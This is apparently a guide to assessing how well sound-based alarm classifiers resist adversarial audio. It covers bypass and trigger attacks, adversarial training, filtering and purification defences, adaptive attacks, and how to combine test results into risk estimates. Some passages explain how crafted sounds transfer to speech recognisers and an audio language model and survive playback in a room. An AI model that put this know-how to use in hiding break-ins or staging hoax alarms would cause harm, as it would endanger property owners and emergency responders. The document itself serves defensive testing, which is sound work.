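A perfect score in the background-noise experiment should make an assessor suspicious, because the researchers added noise to every gunshot or glass break and left the other sounds clean, in both training and testing. A classifier could therefore get every answer right by detecting only the noise. If it learned that shortcut, an owner would get a gunshot alert whenever traffic passed. The researchers did not run the simple test for this, which is to play the noise without a gunshot and count the false alarms.

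It is less clear whether the white-noise experiment had the same flaw, because the paper gives two different counts of the noisy training clips. The retrained classifier also recognised nearly clean gunshots 98% of the time, so it can't have relied on loud noise alone. But the other test sounds were clean, so the classifier's false alarm rate in noise is unknown.

The second defence, spectral gating, estimates the noise in each frequency band and mutes whatever falls below a threshold. It usually needs a sample of the noise alone. A defender wouldn't have one, so dos Santos and Nilizadeh used the whole recording as the sample. With white noise at 0.05, gunshot accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.62, which corresponds to detecting about 24% of the shots instead of 18%.

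The filter's results for breaking glass were erratic. At the highest noise level, it raised accuracy from 0.61 to 0.98, although the text describes the improvement for glass as at most 1%. At a noise level of 0.05, it lowered accuracy from 0.93 to 0.57. The results at the levels just above and below were 0.96 and 0.97, so the low figure could be a mistake, or the filter may sometimes remove the sound of the glass along with the noise. Manufacturers should test any such filter on quiet and distant events before relying on it.

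### How to run the comparison

An assessor can begin by processing audio files to simulate playback in many rooms, which takes little effort with public collections of impulse responses. The assessor can also add background sound and compression before submitting the files to the product. Each crafted clip needs a clean version and a version with plain noise at the same SNR, with all three processed in the same way. If the attack does no better than noise in most simulated rooms, testing it in a real room is less urgent.

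The assessor should run the physical test on a unit they have permission to use, with the connection to police or guards switched off. The test needs at least the following conditions, run in random order because background noise in a building changes during the day.

| What the tester plays or does | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Event alone | The product's ordinary detection rate |
| Event with ordinary noise | How much any sound of that loudness hides |
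| Event with crafted sound | The effect of the attack |
| Event with the crafted sound reversed | Whether the order of the sounds matters, or only their frequencies |
| Crafted sound alone | How often the attack triggers an alarm |
| Ordinary noise alone | How often noise triggers an alarm |

For a bypass, the tester should play the event and the crafted sound from different places and vary the delay between them. For a trigger, both can come from one loudspeaker. The tester should measure the loudness of the event and of the added sound separately at the product's microphone, because the SNR can't be calculated from one combined reading.

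Before testing a bypass with recorded events, the tester has to confirm that the product responds to recordings. The Nest devices detected none of the 15 recordings played to them. A tester who played a crafted sound alongside those recordings would have measured a 100% success rate for the attack, even though the devices would have missed the recordings anyway. Testing such a product requires real events, so the tester would have to break a lot of glass or, for gunshots, use a firing range or an official trial like the one planned in Chicago.

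Suppose a product detects 90 of 100 real breaks in quiet, 70 of 100 in ordinary noise, and 40 of 100 with a crafted sound of the same loudness. Noise lowers detection by 20 percentage points, and crafting the sound lowers it by another 30. If the product instead detected 68 with the crafted sound, the difference from ordinary noise could easily be due to chance, and the assessor would have no evidence that crafting helped.

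That second result would still leave the product unsafe, because a burglar who can hide a break-in with a noisy machine doesn't need a substitute model or gradients. The owner would need a product that copes better with noise before one that resists crafted attacks.

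## Choose defences and test them against an attacker who knows them

If a product does badly in these tests, its maker can try adding a defence. Most published defences work against the attacks their designers tried, but an attacker who knows about a defence can adapt to it, and attacks often become more successful again. An assessor therefore needs results for an attack adapted to the defence. They also need to know how much the defence reduces accuracy when there is no attack, because missing more real gunshots every day is a serious drawback if an attack may never come.

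### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer crafts altered recordings during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. For each clip x with label y, the developer looks for the most harmful small change δ, then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss on it:

minimise over the weights: average over clips of [ maximum over small δ of loss(x + δ, y) ]

The inner search is itself an attack, so a thorough search makes training many times slower. Developers often save time by computing the gradient only once per clip.

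Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020), in *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, used this shortcut on six image-style networks that classify everyday sounds. They then attacked the networks' spectrograms with six stronger methods, five of which used the model's gradients. With a limit on the size of the change, the attacks fooled the adversarially trained networks 49% to 59% of the time, compared with apparently more than 90% for the original networks under the same limit. Without the limit, the rate rose above 90% on every adversarially trained network, though the attacks needed changes about twice as large on average.

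Accuracy on clean recordings fell by 7% to 29%, and by 18% on average. One network's accuracy on street sounds fell from 89% to roughly two-thirds. For an alarm, that loss would usually outweigh the protection gained.

Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, found that adversarial training can also improve accuracy. They trained two networks on clear recordings of individual birds and tested them on seven collections of recordings from fixed field microphones, which included background noise and overlapping calls. The average precision score rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for one network and 0.42 for the other. The largest gain, from 0.25 to 0.32, came on an especially noisy collection, but some collections showed none.

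A gunshot detector trained on clean library recordings and installed on a street faces a similar change of conditions. The 2020 study tested its networks on recordings much like their training data, so it could not have found this benefit. The training methods also differed. Heinrich and colleagues kept the ordinary loss on clean clips and added a penalty when a small change to the clip altered the model's output, whereas the formula in the 2020 study puts all the weight on altered clips.

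The bird classifiers were still easy to attack. Heinrich and colleagues trained them against one-step attacks that changed each value of the rescaled spectrogram by up to 0.1. A ten-step attack half that size, aimed at the model's output, removed more than 99% of their performance. When an attack of the same size disturbed the model's internal representation instead, the better network kept 56% of its performance, compared with 2% after ordinary training. Testing with only this second attack would have made the defence look fairly good.

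#### Effect on transferred attacks

Neither study measured transfer attacks, which matter most for a product whose weights are secret. Results on images suggest that adversarial training helps much more against these attacks. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) report that the success rate of one of the strongest transfer attacks fell from 87% to 2% when the target was adversarially trained. A likely reason is that fooling such a target takes a larger change than fooling the ordinary substitute model used to build the attack.

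Attackers can recover some of the loss by using an adversarially trained substitute, which raised success by 6.5 percentage points on average. The success rate of one attack that combines several substitutes with queries rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. A tester should therefore include a substitute with the same kind of training as the product. Nobody seems to have run this comparison on sound event classifiers.

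### TransferBreaker

TransferBreaker, which Nafez and colleagues released in October 2026, is a form of adversarial training for products built on a public model. They crafted quiet changes, at an SNR of at least 27 dB, on public speech recognisers such as Whisper and tested them on privately fine-tuned versions. Without any queries, the attack raised the average word error rate from 16% to 93%. Increasing the fine-tuning speech from 30 hours to 1,000 lowered the word error rate under attack by only four or five points, and it stayed around 82%.

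Their defence adds two terms to the ordinary training loss:

loss(x) + 4 · loss(x + δ) + 2.5 · distance between h(x + δ) and h₀(x)

Here h is the private model's internal representation and h₀ is the frozen public model's. The last term keeps the private model's representation of an altered recording close to the public model's representation of the clean one. Half of the changes δ come from the public model's gradients, which an outsider would use. The other half combine gradients from both models, to prepare for attackers with a better substitute for the private model.

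The averages below come from the published results for two languages and three models. In the last column, the attacker has trained a substitute with the same defence on different speech data.

| How the private model was trained | Wrong words, clean speech | Attack from the public model | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13% | 91% | Not reported |
| Standard adversarial training | 17% | 38% | 45% |
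| Training only on attacks from the public model | 15% | 23% | 57% |
| TransferBreaker | 16% | 24% | 43% |

Training only on attacks from the public model gives the best result against those attacks and the worst against the adapted one. TransferBreaker is much better than standard adversarial training against the simple attack, but only slightly better against the adapted one. An attacker with white-box access can still make the defended models get 55% to 61% of words wrong.

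Nafez and colleagues tested TransferBreaker only on speech, so there is no evidence yet that it works for sound events. It should be easy to adapt, because a developer who fine-tunes CLAP on gunshots can craft changes on the public checkpoint in the same way. But the tests covered only attacks that aim for any wrong transcript, which corresponds to a bypass, and not attacks that force a chosen output, as a trigger requires.

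The defence also covers only small changes to an existing recording, not generated audio like that of Torp and colleagues. A developer could add generated clips to the training set, but would first need people to confirm what those clips sound like.

### Filtering the input

A filter alters every recording before it reaches the model, to try to destroy the attacker's change while leaving the event recognisable. Common filters smooth the recording, compress it or remove its high frequencies. They take little compute and need no retraining, but *De-AntiFake* (2025) describes them as easy to use and ineffective. The best of the four filters that Su and colleagues tried against Mirage and Mute still let about half of the intended changes through.

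Filters seem better at stopping triggers than bypasses. *IO-RAE* (2026), which alters speech to keep it private, reports results for seven filters. A speech recogniser output the attacker's chosen words 8% to 59% of the time, depending on the filter, but got the transcript wrong at least 98.5% of the time with every filter. A filter can easily disturb the precise pattern that leads to one chosen output without restoring the correct output. The hall echo in the 2019 sound event tests likewise did more to prevent triggers than bypasses.

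A more elaborate method, diffusion purification, adds noise to the recording and then uses a generative model to reconstruct clean audio from it. Nafez and colleagues compared it with an ordinary speech denoiser on one of their Portuguese models:

| Defence | Wrong words, clean speech | Wrong words, attack from the public model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 83.6% |
| Speech denoiser | 14.2% | 62.5% |
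| Diffusion purification | 29.4% | 54.4% |
| TransferBreaker | 15.1% | 21.7% |

Purification more than doubled the errors on clean speech and still left over half the words wrong under attack. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) points out that purification which improves speech recognition can remove the traces that reveal fake speech. In an alarm, a purifier trained on speech might similarly remove a distant gunshot as noise.

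Playback in a room can make a filter look more effective than it is. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports that full-strength noise reduction cut the success rate of an attack on an audio language model to 0% when a phone had re-recorded the sound, but only to 70% when the researchers submitted the original file. The researchers had not included noise reduction when they crafted the attack, as an attacker who expected it would.

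#### Purifiers under an adapted attack

*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) tests several purifiers against attacks that account for them. The system being attacked checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person. The paper reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. Guessing would give 50%.

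| Defence | Equal error rate under an attack adapted to it |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Small random noise | 42% |
| Learned noise (PnP-Gaussian) | 53% |
| Diffusion purifier (AudioPure) | 10% |
| New diffusion-based purifier (PnP-Diff) | 11% |
| PnP-Diff followed by AudioPure | 12% |

The learned noise left the system no better than guessing, while the diffusion purifiers protected it well. The two purifiers together did no better than either alone (last row), so owners have little reason to expect that stacking defences will add protection. The attacks used only 50 steps, and diffusion purifiers are random and slow to compute gradients through, so an attacker who spends more time might do better.

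### An early defence that replaced the network

*A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2019) combines filtering with an older kind of classifier, a support vector machine (SVM). The defence turns each recording into a wavelet spectrogram, sharpens it, discards its least important components and smooths it with a denoising network. It then summarises small patches of the result with hand-designed features and passes these to the SVM, which separates labels with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

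On UrbanSound8K, with the same processed spectrograms for every classifier, the results were:

| Classifier | Accuracy on clean clips | Fooled by attacks designed for neural networks | Fooled by an attack designed for SVMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 87% | 92–95% | 47% |
| AlexNet | 90% | 93–94% | 46% |
| Plain SVM | 73% | 57–63% | 91% |
| Their system | 86% | 48–53% | 59% |

The plain SVM looks much safer than the networks until it is tested with an attack designed for SVMs. The full system did better than the plain one against both kinds of attack, and its accuracy was only four points below the best network's. On ESC-50 the gap was 11 points, and the system's accuracy was 60%. Its low fooling rates there, between 46% and 53%, are hard to interpret because the paper's definition seems to include every misclassified clip, and the system already mislabelled 40% of clean clips.

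None of the attacks targeted the complete pipeline. Its patch features block the gradient, which can make an attack fail without making the model more robust. A year later, two of the same researchers warned in the 2020 study of adversarial training that stronger attacks consistently defeat defences that obscure the gradient. Esmaeilpour and colleagues also altered spectrograms instead of audio, so their results don't show what an attacker could do with a playable sound.

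### Detecting altered audio

A detector flags suspicious recordings and leaves the classifier unchanged. Park, Ji and Kim (2021), in *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising*, noticed that when speech has been altered, the recogniser often scores the attacker's chosen letter only slightly above the alternatives. They therefore add random noise to the recogniser's logits and treat a large change in the transcript as a sign of an attack.

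They compared this with three older detectors on 500 altered files from Carlini and Wagner's speech attack and 500 recordings of Yakura and Sakuma's attack played through the air. The last column shows the share of 500 clean recordings, also played through the air, that each detector wrongly flagged.

| What the detector changes | Attacks missed, files | Attacks missed, through the air | Clean recordings flagged |
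|---|---|---|---|
| Removes high frequencies | 0% | 98.6% | 0% |
| Splits the recording in half | 14.2% | 58.8% | 5.4% |
| Adds simulated echo | 0% | 10.6% | 2.0% |
| Adds noise to the logits | 0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |

The first detector caught every altered file but almost none of the played recordings. Yakura and Sakuma had designed their attack to survive filters and echoes so that it would work in a room. This also hid it from a detector that relies on filtering, so they did not have to know that the detector existed.

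Park and colleagues did not test an attack adapted to their method, which they expect to be difficult because of the computing required. Such an attack may be easier against a sound classifier, since the attacker has to protect only one label instead of a whole sentence. The 2020 attacks by Subramanian and colleagues already continued until the wrong label had a probability of up to 0.95, which leaves a wide margin, possibly wider than that of a genuine but distant gunshot.

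False flags are also a bigger problem for an alarm that listens all day. A detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of clean clips and checks one clip a second raises more than 500 flags a day, nearly all of them false. An owner who only wants to catch triggers can run the detector just when the classifier reports an event, which might be a few times a week. Catching bypasses requires checking every clip, because the classifier has labelled the hidden event as harmless.

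### Models with different front ends

An owner can also run two classifiers and compare their answers. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists a similar defence for speech recognisers, in which several models check each other's output. This defence depends on attacks failing to transfer between the models. Transfer rates between different front ends were low in the 2020 sound study, which is encouraging, but louder attacks did transfer in the music study.

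Two public encoders add little protection, because an attacker who has both can craft one change against them at once, as Torp and colleagues did with four CLAP checkpoints. A second model protects better if the maker trains it from scratch on private recordings and never ships it to customers.

As with a second sensor, requiring both models to agree before raising the alarm makes triggers harder and bypasses easier, and letting either model raise it does the reverse. An owner who wants some protection from both attacks can have the alarm go off automatically when both models detect the event, and send disagreements to a person.

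### How to adapt the attack to the defence

A defence tested only against older attacks looks more effective than it is, because those attacks were not designed to get around it. The tester should assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works and optimises the attack against both the model and the defence.

For a filter, the tester puts the filter inside the optimisation. If g is the filter and r stands for its random settings, the attack minimises

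size of δ + c · average over r of f(g_r(x + δ))

where f is the penalty from the Carlini–Wagner attack. This is the same method that prepares a sound for many simulated rooms. Some filters, such as MP3 compression, have steps that block the gradient. The tester can then run the real filter when computing the output and use a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient. For a detector, the tester adds its suspicion score to the sum, so that the attack has to fool the classifier and stay below the detector's threshold. For adversarial training, the test needs many gradient steps, several random starting points and a substitute with the same kind of training.

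A weak attack can make any defence look strong, so the tester should also check the attack itself:

- Success should approach 100% as the permitted change becomes very large.
- An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step when both use the product's own gradients.
- An attack with white-box access should do at least as well as a transferred one of the same size.

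If any of these fails, the attack probably has a blocked gradient or bad settings, so a low success rate is not evidence of safety.

The comparison should keep the loudness of the attacker's changes fixed. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) describes a fake-speech detector trained to resist changes between 4 and 8 kHz. Its equal error rate was 3.8% under a standard attack and 7.9% under an attack designed around this frequency band. But the second attack could also make changes 2.5 times as large. The error rate of an undefended detector, which gave the attacker nothing to adapt to, rose from 11.4% to 22.1%, nearly the same proportional increase. The larger changes may therefore explain the whole rise, and the effect of adaptation remains unknown.

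### How much secrecy is worth

Keeping the model secret takes little effort and does not reduce accuracy. Without access to the model, an attacker lacks the gradients and scores that the most effective attacks need. Secrecy may also hide the front end and any filters, which can matter because an attack adapted to one defence may fail when that defence is absent. In the speaker verification tests, the attack that raised the error rate to 53% with the learned noise in place produced an error rate of only 1.2% when the researchers removed the noise.

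The results for TransferBreaker give a rough idea of how much each secret protects. The ranges below cover two languages and two models.

| What the attacker has | Wrong words |
|---|---|
| The public model | 22–33% |
| The public model and the defence method | 41–49% |
| All of that and the private training data | 45–53% |
| The private model's weights | 55–61% |

Knowing the defence method made the largest difference, and makers can rarely keep the method secret for long, especially if it is a published one. Keeping the weights secret still helped when the attacker knew everything else, but only by eight or nine points.

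Keeping the model secret fails as a defence if an attacker can guess which public encoder the product uses, buy a device with the model inside, or get the weights from an employee. A company can replace a leaked password in minutes, but to replace a leaked model it must retrain the model and update every installed device.

A maker can measure how much its product's security depends on secrecy by running each test twice, once with only what an outsider could obtain and once with full access to the model. If attacks succeed 5% of the time in the first test and 95% in the second, a leak of the model would remove almost all of the product's protection. Secrecy is no reason to refuse outside testing, because independent testers can work under a confidentiality agreement.

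### Safeguards outside the model

Some of the most useful protections do not depend on the classifier. The case for them is mostly practical reasoning, because published attack studies rarely test complete systems.

| Safeguard | Against a bypass | Against a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Second sensor, both must agree | Makes it easier | Strong |
| Second sensor, either can raise the alarm | Strong | Makes false alarms more common |
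| Person listens before anyone responds | No help | Strong, unless people also mistake the sound |
| Person samples discarded sounds | Reveals repeated attacks | No help |
| Limits on queries | Slows attacks that need queries | Slows attacks that need queries |
| Logging | Helps investigators afterwards | Helps investigators afterwards |

A second sensor that measures something other than sound, such as muzzle flash or vibration in a window, is hard to fool with a loudspeaker. Suppose a microphone and a flash sensor each detect 90% of shots, independently of each other. If an alarm requires both sensors, the system detects 81% of shots in normal use, and none if an attacker stops the microphone from detecting them. If either sensor can raise an alarm, the system detects 99% normally and 90% under the same attack. The second arrangement is usually better for an owner who fears break-ins or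 shootings, with a person checking alarms that come from only one sensor.

Human review can also help against bypasses if people listen to some of the sounds the classifier discards. Reviewers who check a random 1 in 100 have a 1% chance of catching a single hidden shot and about a 40% chance of catching at least one of 50. Checking the loudest discarded sounds first would improve those odds.

Query limits help only when the attacker needs the product's answers, and an attacker can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. An upload service can therefore also look for long runs of nearly identical files across accounts.

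Logs rarely prevent an attack, but they can help an owner detect one afterwards. A useful record contains the audio that reached the classifier, the score for each label and the version of the model. Storing audio raises privacy concerns, which is one reason to delete it quickly, but scores take little space and reveal much less. If an owner keeps audio for even a few days, they can run a second classifier over it to look for events that the first one missed. The second classifier can be slow because it does not have to raise alarms in real time.

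## Combine the measurements into an estimate of risk

After these tests an assessor has several separate percentages, and none of them is the chance that somebody could fool the installed system. To estimate that, the assessor multiplies the rates in the order in which an attack meets each obstacle. An attack crafted without access to the product has to work on the substitute (S), transfer to the product (T), survive delivery (D) and get past any person who checks the result (H):

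P(success) = P(S) · P(T | S) · P(D | S and T) · P(H | S, T and D)

The bar means "given", so P(T | S) is the transfer rate, and P(D | S and T) is the share of transferring sounds that still work after playback or upload.

### A worked example

A hypothetical shop has a glass-break alarm whose maker trained the classifier from scratch and runs it on its own server. When the classifier classifies a sound as breaking glass, someone at a monitoring centre listens to the recording before sending a guard.

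Suppose a tester measured a transfer rate of 8.9% for both aims. The 8.9% comes from the spectrogram DenseNet in the 2020 transfer study, and the 92% below is how often Subramanian and colleagues' attacks succeeded on their substitute model. The other rates are made up.

| Step | Bypass by a burglar | Trigger by a hoaxer |
|---|---|---|
| Works on the substitute | 92% | 100% (the hoaxer discards failures) |
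| Transfers to the product | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Survives delivery | 30% | 60% |
| Passes the human check | 100% (nobody listens) | 20% |
| **One attempt succeeds** | **2.5%** | **1.1%** |
| **At least one of ten independent attempts succeeds** | Not applicable | **10%** |

The burglar's delivery rate is lower because the glass and the added sound come from different places.

With an 8.9% transfer rate, a single bypass attempt succeeds at most 8.9% of the time, because the other steps in the chain can only lower the figure. A hoaxer needs just one success. If every transferring sound also survived the room and convinced the reviewer, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

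1 − (1 − 0.089)¹⁰ = 61%

In the example, the room and the reviewer reduce this to 10%.

The 61% also assumes that the attacker doesn't need a particular label, because the 8.9% transfer rate counts any change of label. A trigger requires the label the attacker chose, and the DenseNet's transfer rate for that was only 0.2%. At that rate, ten independent attempts succeed about 2% of the time, before accounting for delivery and review. Using the 8.9% rate for a trigger could overstate the risk thirtyfold.

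The alarm's ordinary misses may matter more than the attack. If the alarm already misses 10% of real breaks, an attack that hides 2.5% of the rest raises the burglar's chance of going unnoticed to only about 12%.

The 8.9% is based on 1,335 clips, so it is accurate to within about 1.5 percentage points. The delivery rate is usually much less certain. If it could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, the bypass estimate ranges from 0.8% to 4.9%, so another day of playback tests would improve the estimate more than testing another thousand files.

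All these figures apply only when someone attempts an attack. Nobody has good records of how often that happens, so the assessor should report the chance of success per attempt and weigh it against the consequences of a missed or false event.

### Where multiplying goes wrong

The formula requires conditional rates, but an assessor often has only averages from separate tests. Suppose half of the crafted sounds are fragile, with a 2% chance of transferring and a 10% chance of still working when played in the room. The other half are robust, with a 16% chance of transferring and an 80% chance of working in the room. The average rates are 9% and 45%, which multiply to about 4%. The true figure is 6.5%, because the sounds more likely to transfer are also more likely to work in the room.

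A sound that transfers is probably also more likely to survive playback, since louder changes tend to do both better. But louder changes may be less likely to pass human review, because they are easier to notice. The tester should therefore play the sounds that transferred, rather than a fresh sample, and give reviewers the recordings that set off the alarm.

The chain can also leave out attacks that succeed only after playback. In Torp and colleagues' tests, targeted success on Audio Flamingo 2 rose from 8% to 18–19% after playback, presumably because some clips worked only then. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a "survival rate" above 200%, which is impossible for a conditional probability.

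An end-to-end test avoids both problems. The tester plays every crafted sound near the product and counts the final outcomes, then uses the rates for individual steps to find out why attacks fail.

### Repeated attempts are correlated

An unchanged classifier usually returns the same result when the same file is submitted twice. If 8.9% of files always work and the rest never do, a hoaxer who submits one file ten times still has only an 8.9% chance of success. With ten unrelated files, the chance that at least one works is 61%. Choosing files so that one tends to work where another fails could raise that chance, but not above 89%, the sum of the ten probabilities.

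The clearest evidence that repeated attempts at the same attack are correlated comes from road signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested printed stickers meant to hide stop signs and speed limits from the cameras of four commercial car models. It tried 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign, three times each. Two combinations worked all three times and the other 28 never worked, so repeating a failed attack gained nothing. If the six successes had fallen at random among the 90 runs, the chance of all six falling in just two combinations would be less than one in a million.

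Changing the sound helps more than repeating it, but the attempts still share the same target model, the same room and often the same substitute. They can also all use a kind of sound that transfers well. On the spectrogram DenseNet, 41% of electric piano clips transferred. If ten attempts were independent and each succeeded at that rate, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time, where success means only that the label changed.

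An attacker can look for clips that are more likely to fool the product without testing them on it. In the 2020 study, the substitute gave an average probability of 0.48 to clean clips that fooled the DenseNet once altered, and 0.58 to those that did not. An attacker who starts with clips that get low probabilities from the substitute may therefore succeed on the first attempt more often than average.

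#### Several decisions about one event

The system can also classify one event several times. Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after it disappeared. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work whenever the camera could detect the sign, while a fake sign has to be detected only once.

Many sound alarms probably behave in a similar way. Suppose an alarm analyses a two-second clip every half second and goes off if any clip is classified as breaking glass. A short crash then appears in four clips. Suppose also that an attack has a 50% chance of fooling the classifier on each clip, independently. A bypass has to fool it on all four clips, which happens 0.5⁴ ≈ 6% of the time. A trigger has to fool it on at least one, which happens 94% of the time. If all four clips always give the same result, both attacks work 50% of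 the time. Neighbouring clips overlap heavily, so the real rates are probably in between, and the tester should count alarms per event instead of labels per clip.

The road-sign tests also show that a published average transfer rate may be too high for most products and far too low for one of them. The original papers reported an average rate of 51.6% between research models, but the overall rate on the cars was 6.7%. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one with a published rate of 18.9% worked every time on one car's stop-sign detection.

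### What a failed test proves

Suppose a tester makes 100 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

A product that attacks fool 3% of the time would still withstand all 100 attempts in about one test in 20. When all n attempts fail, the usual shortcut for the upper limit on the attack's success rate is 3/n, at 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a medical research paper, recommends a formula that also allows other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the upper limit after 100 failed attempts is about 4.5%.

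The same test is much less reassuring about triggers, because a hoaxer can try again:

| Independent attempts, all failed | Highest plausible rate for one attempt | Highest plausible chance of success in ten independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

These limits are valid only if the attempts are independent. If a tester plays 20 sounds five times each and the repeats always agree, the test contains 20 independent attempts, not 100, and the limit is 14%.

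The limits also apply only to the attacks and substitutes tested. In the road-sign experiment, each of the two successful attacks worked with one substitute and failed with the other on the same car and sign. A tester who had picked the wrong substitute would have recorded only failures, and more repeats would not have changed that.

Even if a tester draws five substitute models at random from those an attacker might use and none produces a working attack, up to 45% of the rest still could. Real attackers also don't choose their substitutes at random. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which deals with drug trials, recommends checking how thorough the detection methods were before trusting a result of zero. A tester can do this by running the same attack on a model already known to be vulnerable.

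### Choosing substitutes by similarity

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes a way to choose substitute models when testing all of them is impossible. It builds on research suggesting that the input changes that fool a network form large, connected regions. If two substitutes' regions overlap, testing the second adds little, so a tester should choose a varied set. Mapping the regions is infeasible, so the method uses the similarity between networks instead.

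The measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). The tester runs the same inputs through two networks and, for a layer in each, records how similar the layer's responses are for every pair of inputs. If K and L are the resulting tables,

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

where HSIC measures how closely two tables vary together. The result lies between 0 and 1, and averaging over layers gives a score for the two networks.

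Cox and Bunzel recommend at least three substitutes, and preferably five or more. At least one should have a CKA of about 0.55 or more with the product, and at least one should have 0.35 or less. The tester crafts attacks on every substitute and tries them on the product. The tester then estimates the risk by regression, which fits a formula that predicts success rates from measurements such as similarity.

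The tester needs access to the product's internal activations, which a maker has but a buyer usually doesn't. The method also assumes that similarity between networks predicts whether attacks transfer between them. The paper reports no experiments and doesn't specify the regression, so the evidence for the method comes from an earlier study of 20 image networks, *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025).

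That study offers mixed support. It used a decision tree, which predicts by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, to estimate attack success rates. The estimates were within one percentage point of the true rate in 91% of cases for targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks and 96% for targeted attacks that use only the model's output. Across all targeted attacks, however, only 8% were that close, and the average squared error was larger than if the tree had always predicted the mean.

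The good results may not come from similarity at all. Klause and Bunzel also gave the tree each network's number of layers, which largely identifies the network, so the tree could have learned how vulnerable each network usually is. In their study, DenseNets had low similarity to the other networks, yet transferred attacks fooled them 83–85% of the time, compared with 75–78% for the VGG networks. In the 2020 sound study, however, the DenseNets were the hardest to fool.

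Other researchers question CKA itself. Davari et al. (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, show that the score can change greatly while a network's behaviour stays nearly the same. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an extreme case in which moving the representation of a single input reduces the CKA between two otherwise identical sets of representations to almost zero. Gupta and colleagues, who also use CKA, call their similarity measures heuristic and say they have not been proven sufficient to capture transfer.

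An alternative measure in *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations* (2024) had a correlation of −0.56 with the success of a one-step attack. A straight-line prediction from this measure would account for about 31% of the variation in that success (the correlation squared).

It is still sensible to use varied substitutes. For a sound classifier, the first choice should still be models an attacker could realistically obtain, with CKA used at most to avoid near-duplicates. A substitute's own robustness to attack doesn't help much in choosing either, since *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that it was not a significant factor in transfer in tests on defended image classifiers.

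The assessor should report the result for each substitute separately, because an attacker needs only the best one. If four substitutes give transfer rates of 2%, 3%, 3% and 20%, the average of 7% understates the risk from the best one. The highest rate may be partly luck, so the assessor should repeat that attack on new clips before using the figure.

### What the assessment report should state

A reader should be able to tell which attacker the estimate applies to and which measurements support it. For the invented shop alarm, the main entries could be:

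| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Access assumed | Attacker has no weights, scores or alarm notifications, but has public datasets and models |
| Substitutes | Four, with the architecture, training data, front end and transfer rate of each |
| SNR | 29 dB in the files; measured separately at the microphone for playback |
| Noise control | Plain noise at the same SNR changed 3% of labels, crafted sound 8.9% |
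| Delivery path | Loudspeaker two metres from the alarm, in a furnished shop; 30% of transferring bypass sounds still worked |
| Clean error rate | Alarm missed 10% of real breaks; false alarms per month without an attack |
| Human check | Reviewers accepted 20% of the trigger sounds that set off the alarm |
| Untested cases | Generated audio, other rooms, louder changes, an attacker with a leaked model |

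The report should also give the number of independent attempts behind each rate, and the version of the model, since an update can change the results.

The list of untested cases should be specific enough to act on. For example, someone whose alarm uses an encoder unrelated to CLAP can tell from the limits Torp and colleagues list that their rates don't apply to it.

The main finding should include its conditions. For the shop alarm, it could read: "A burglar without access to the model, using the best of our four substitutes, would hide an otherwise detectable break about 2.5% of the time (plausible range 0.8% to 4.9%). We did not test an attacker who has access to the model."
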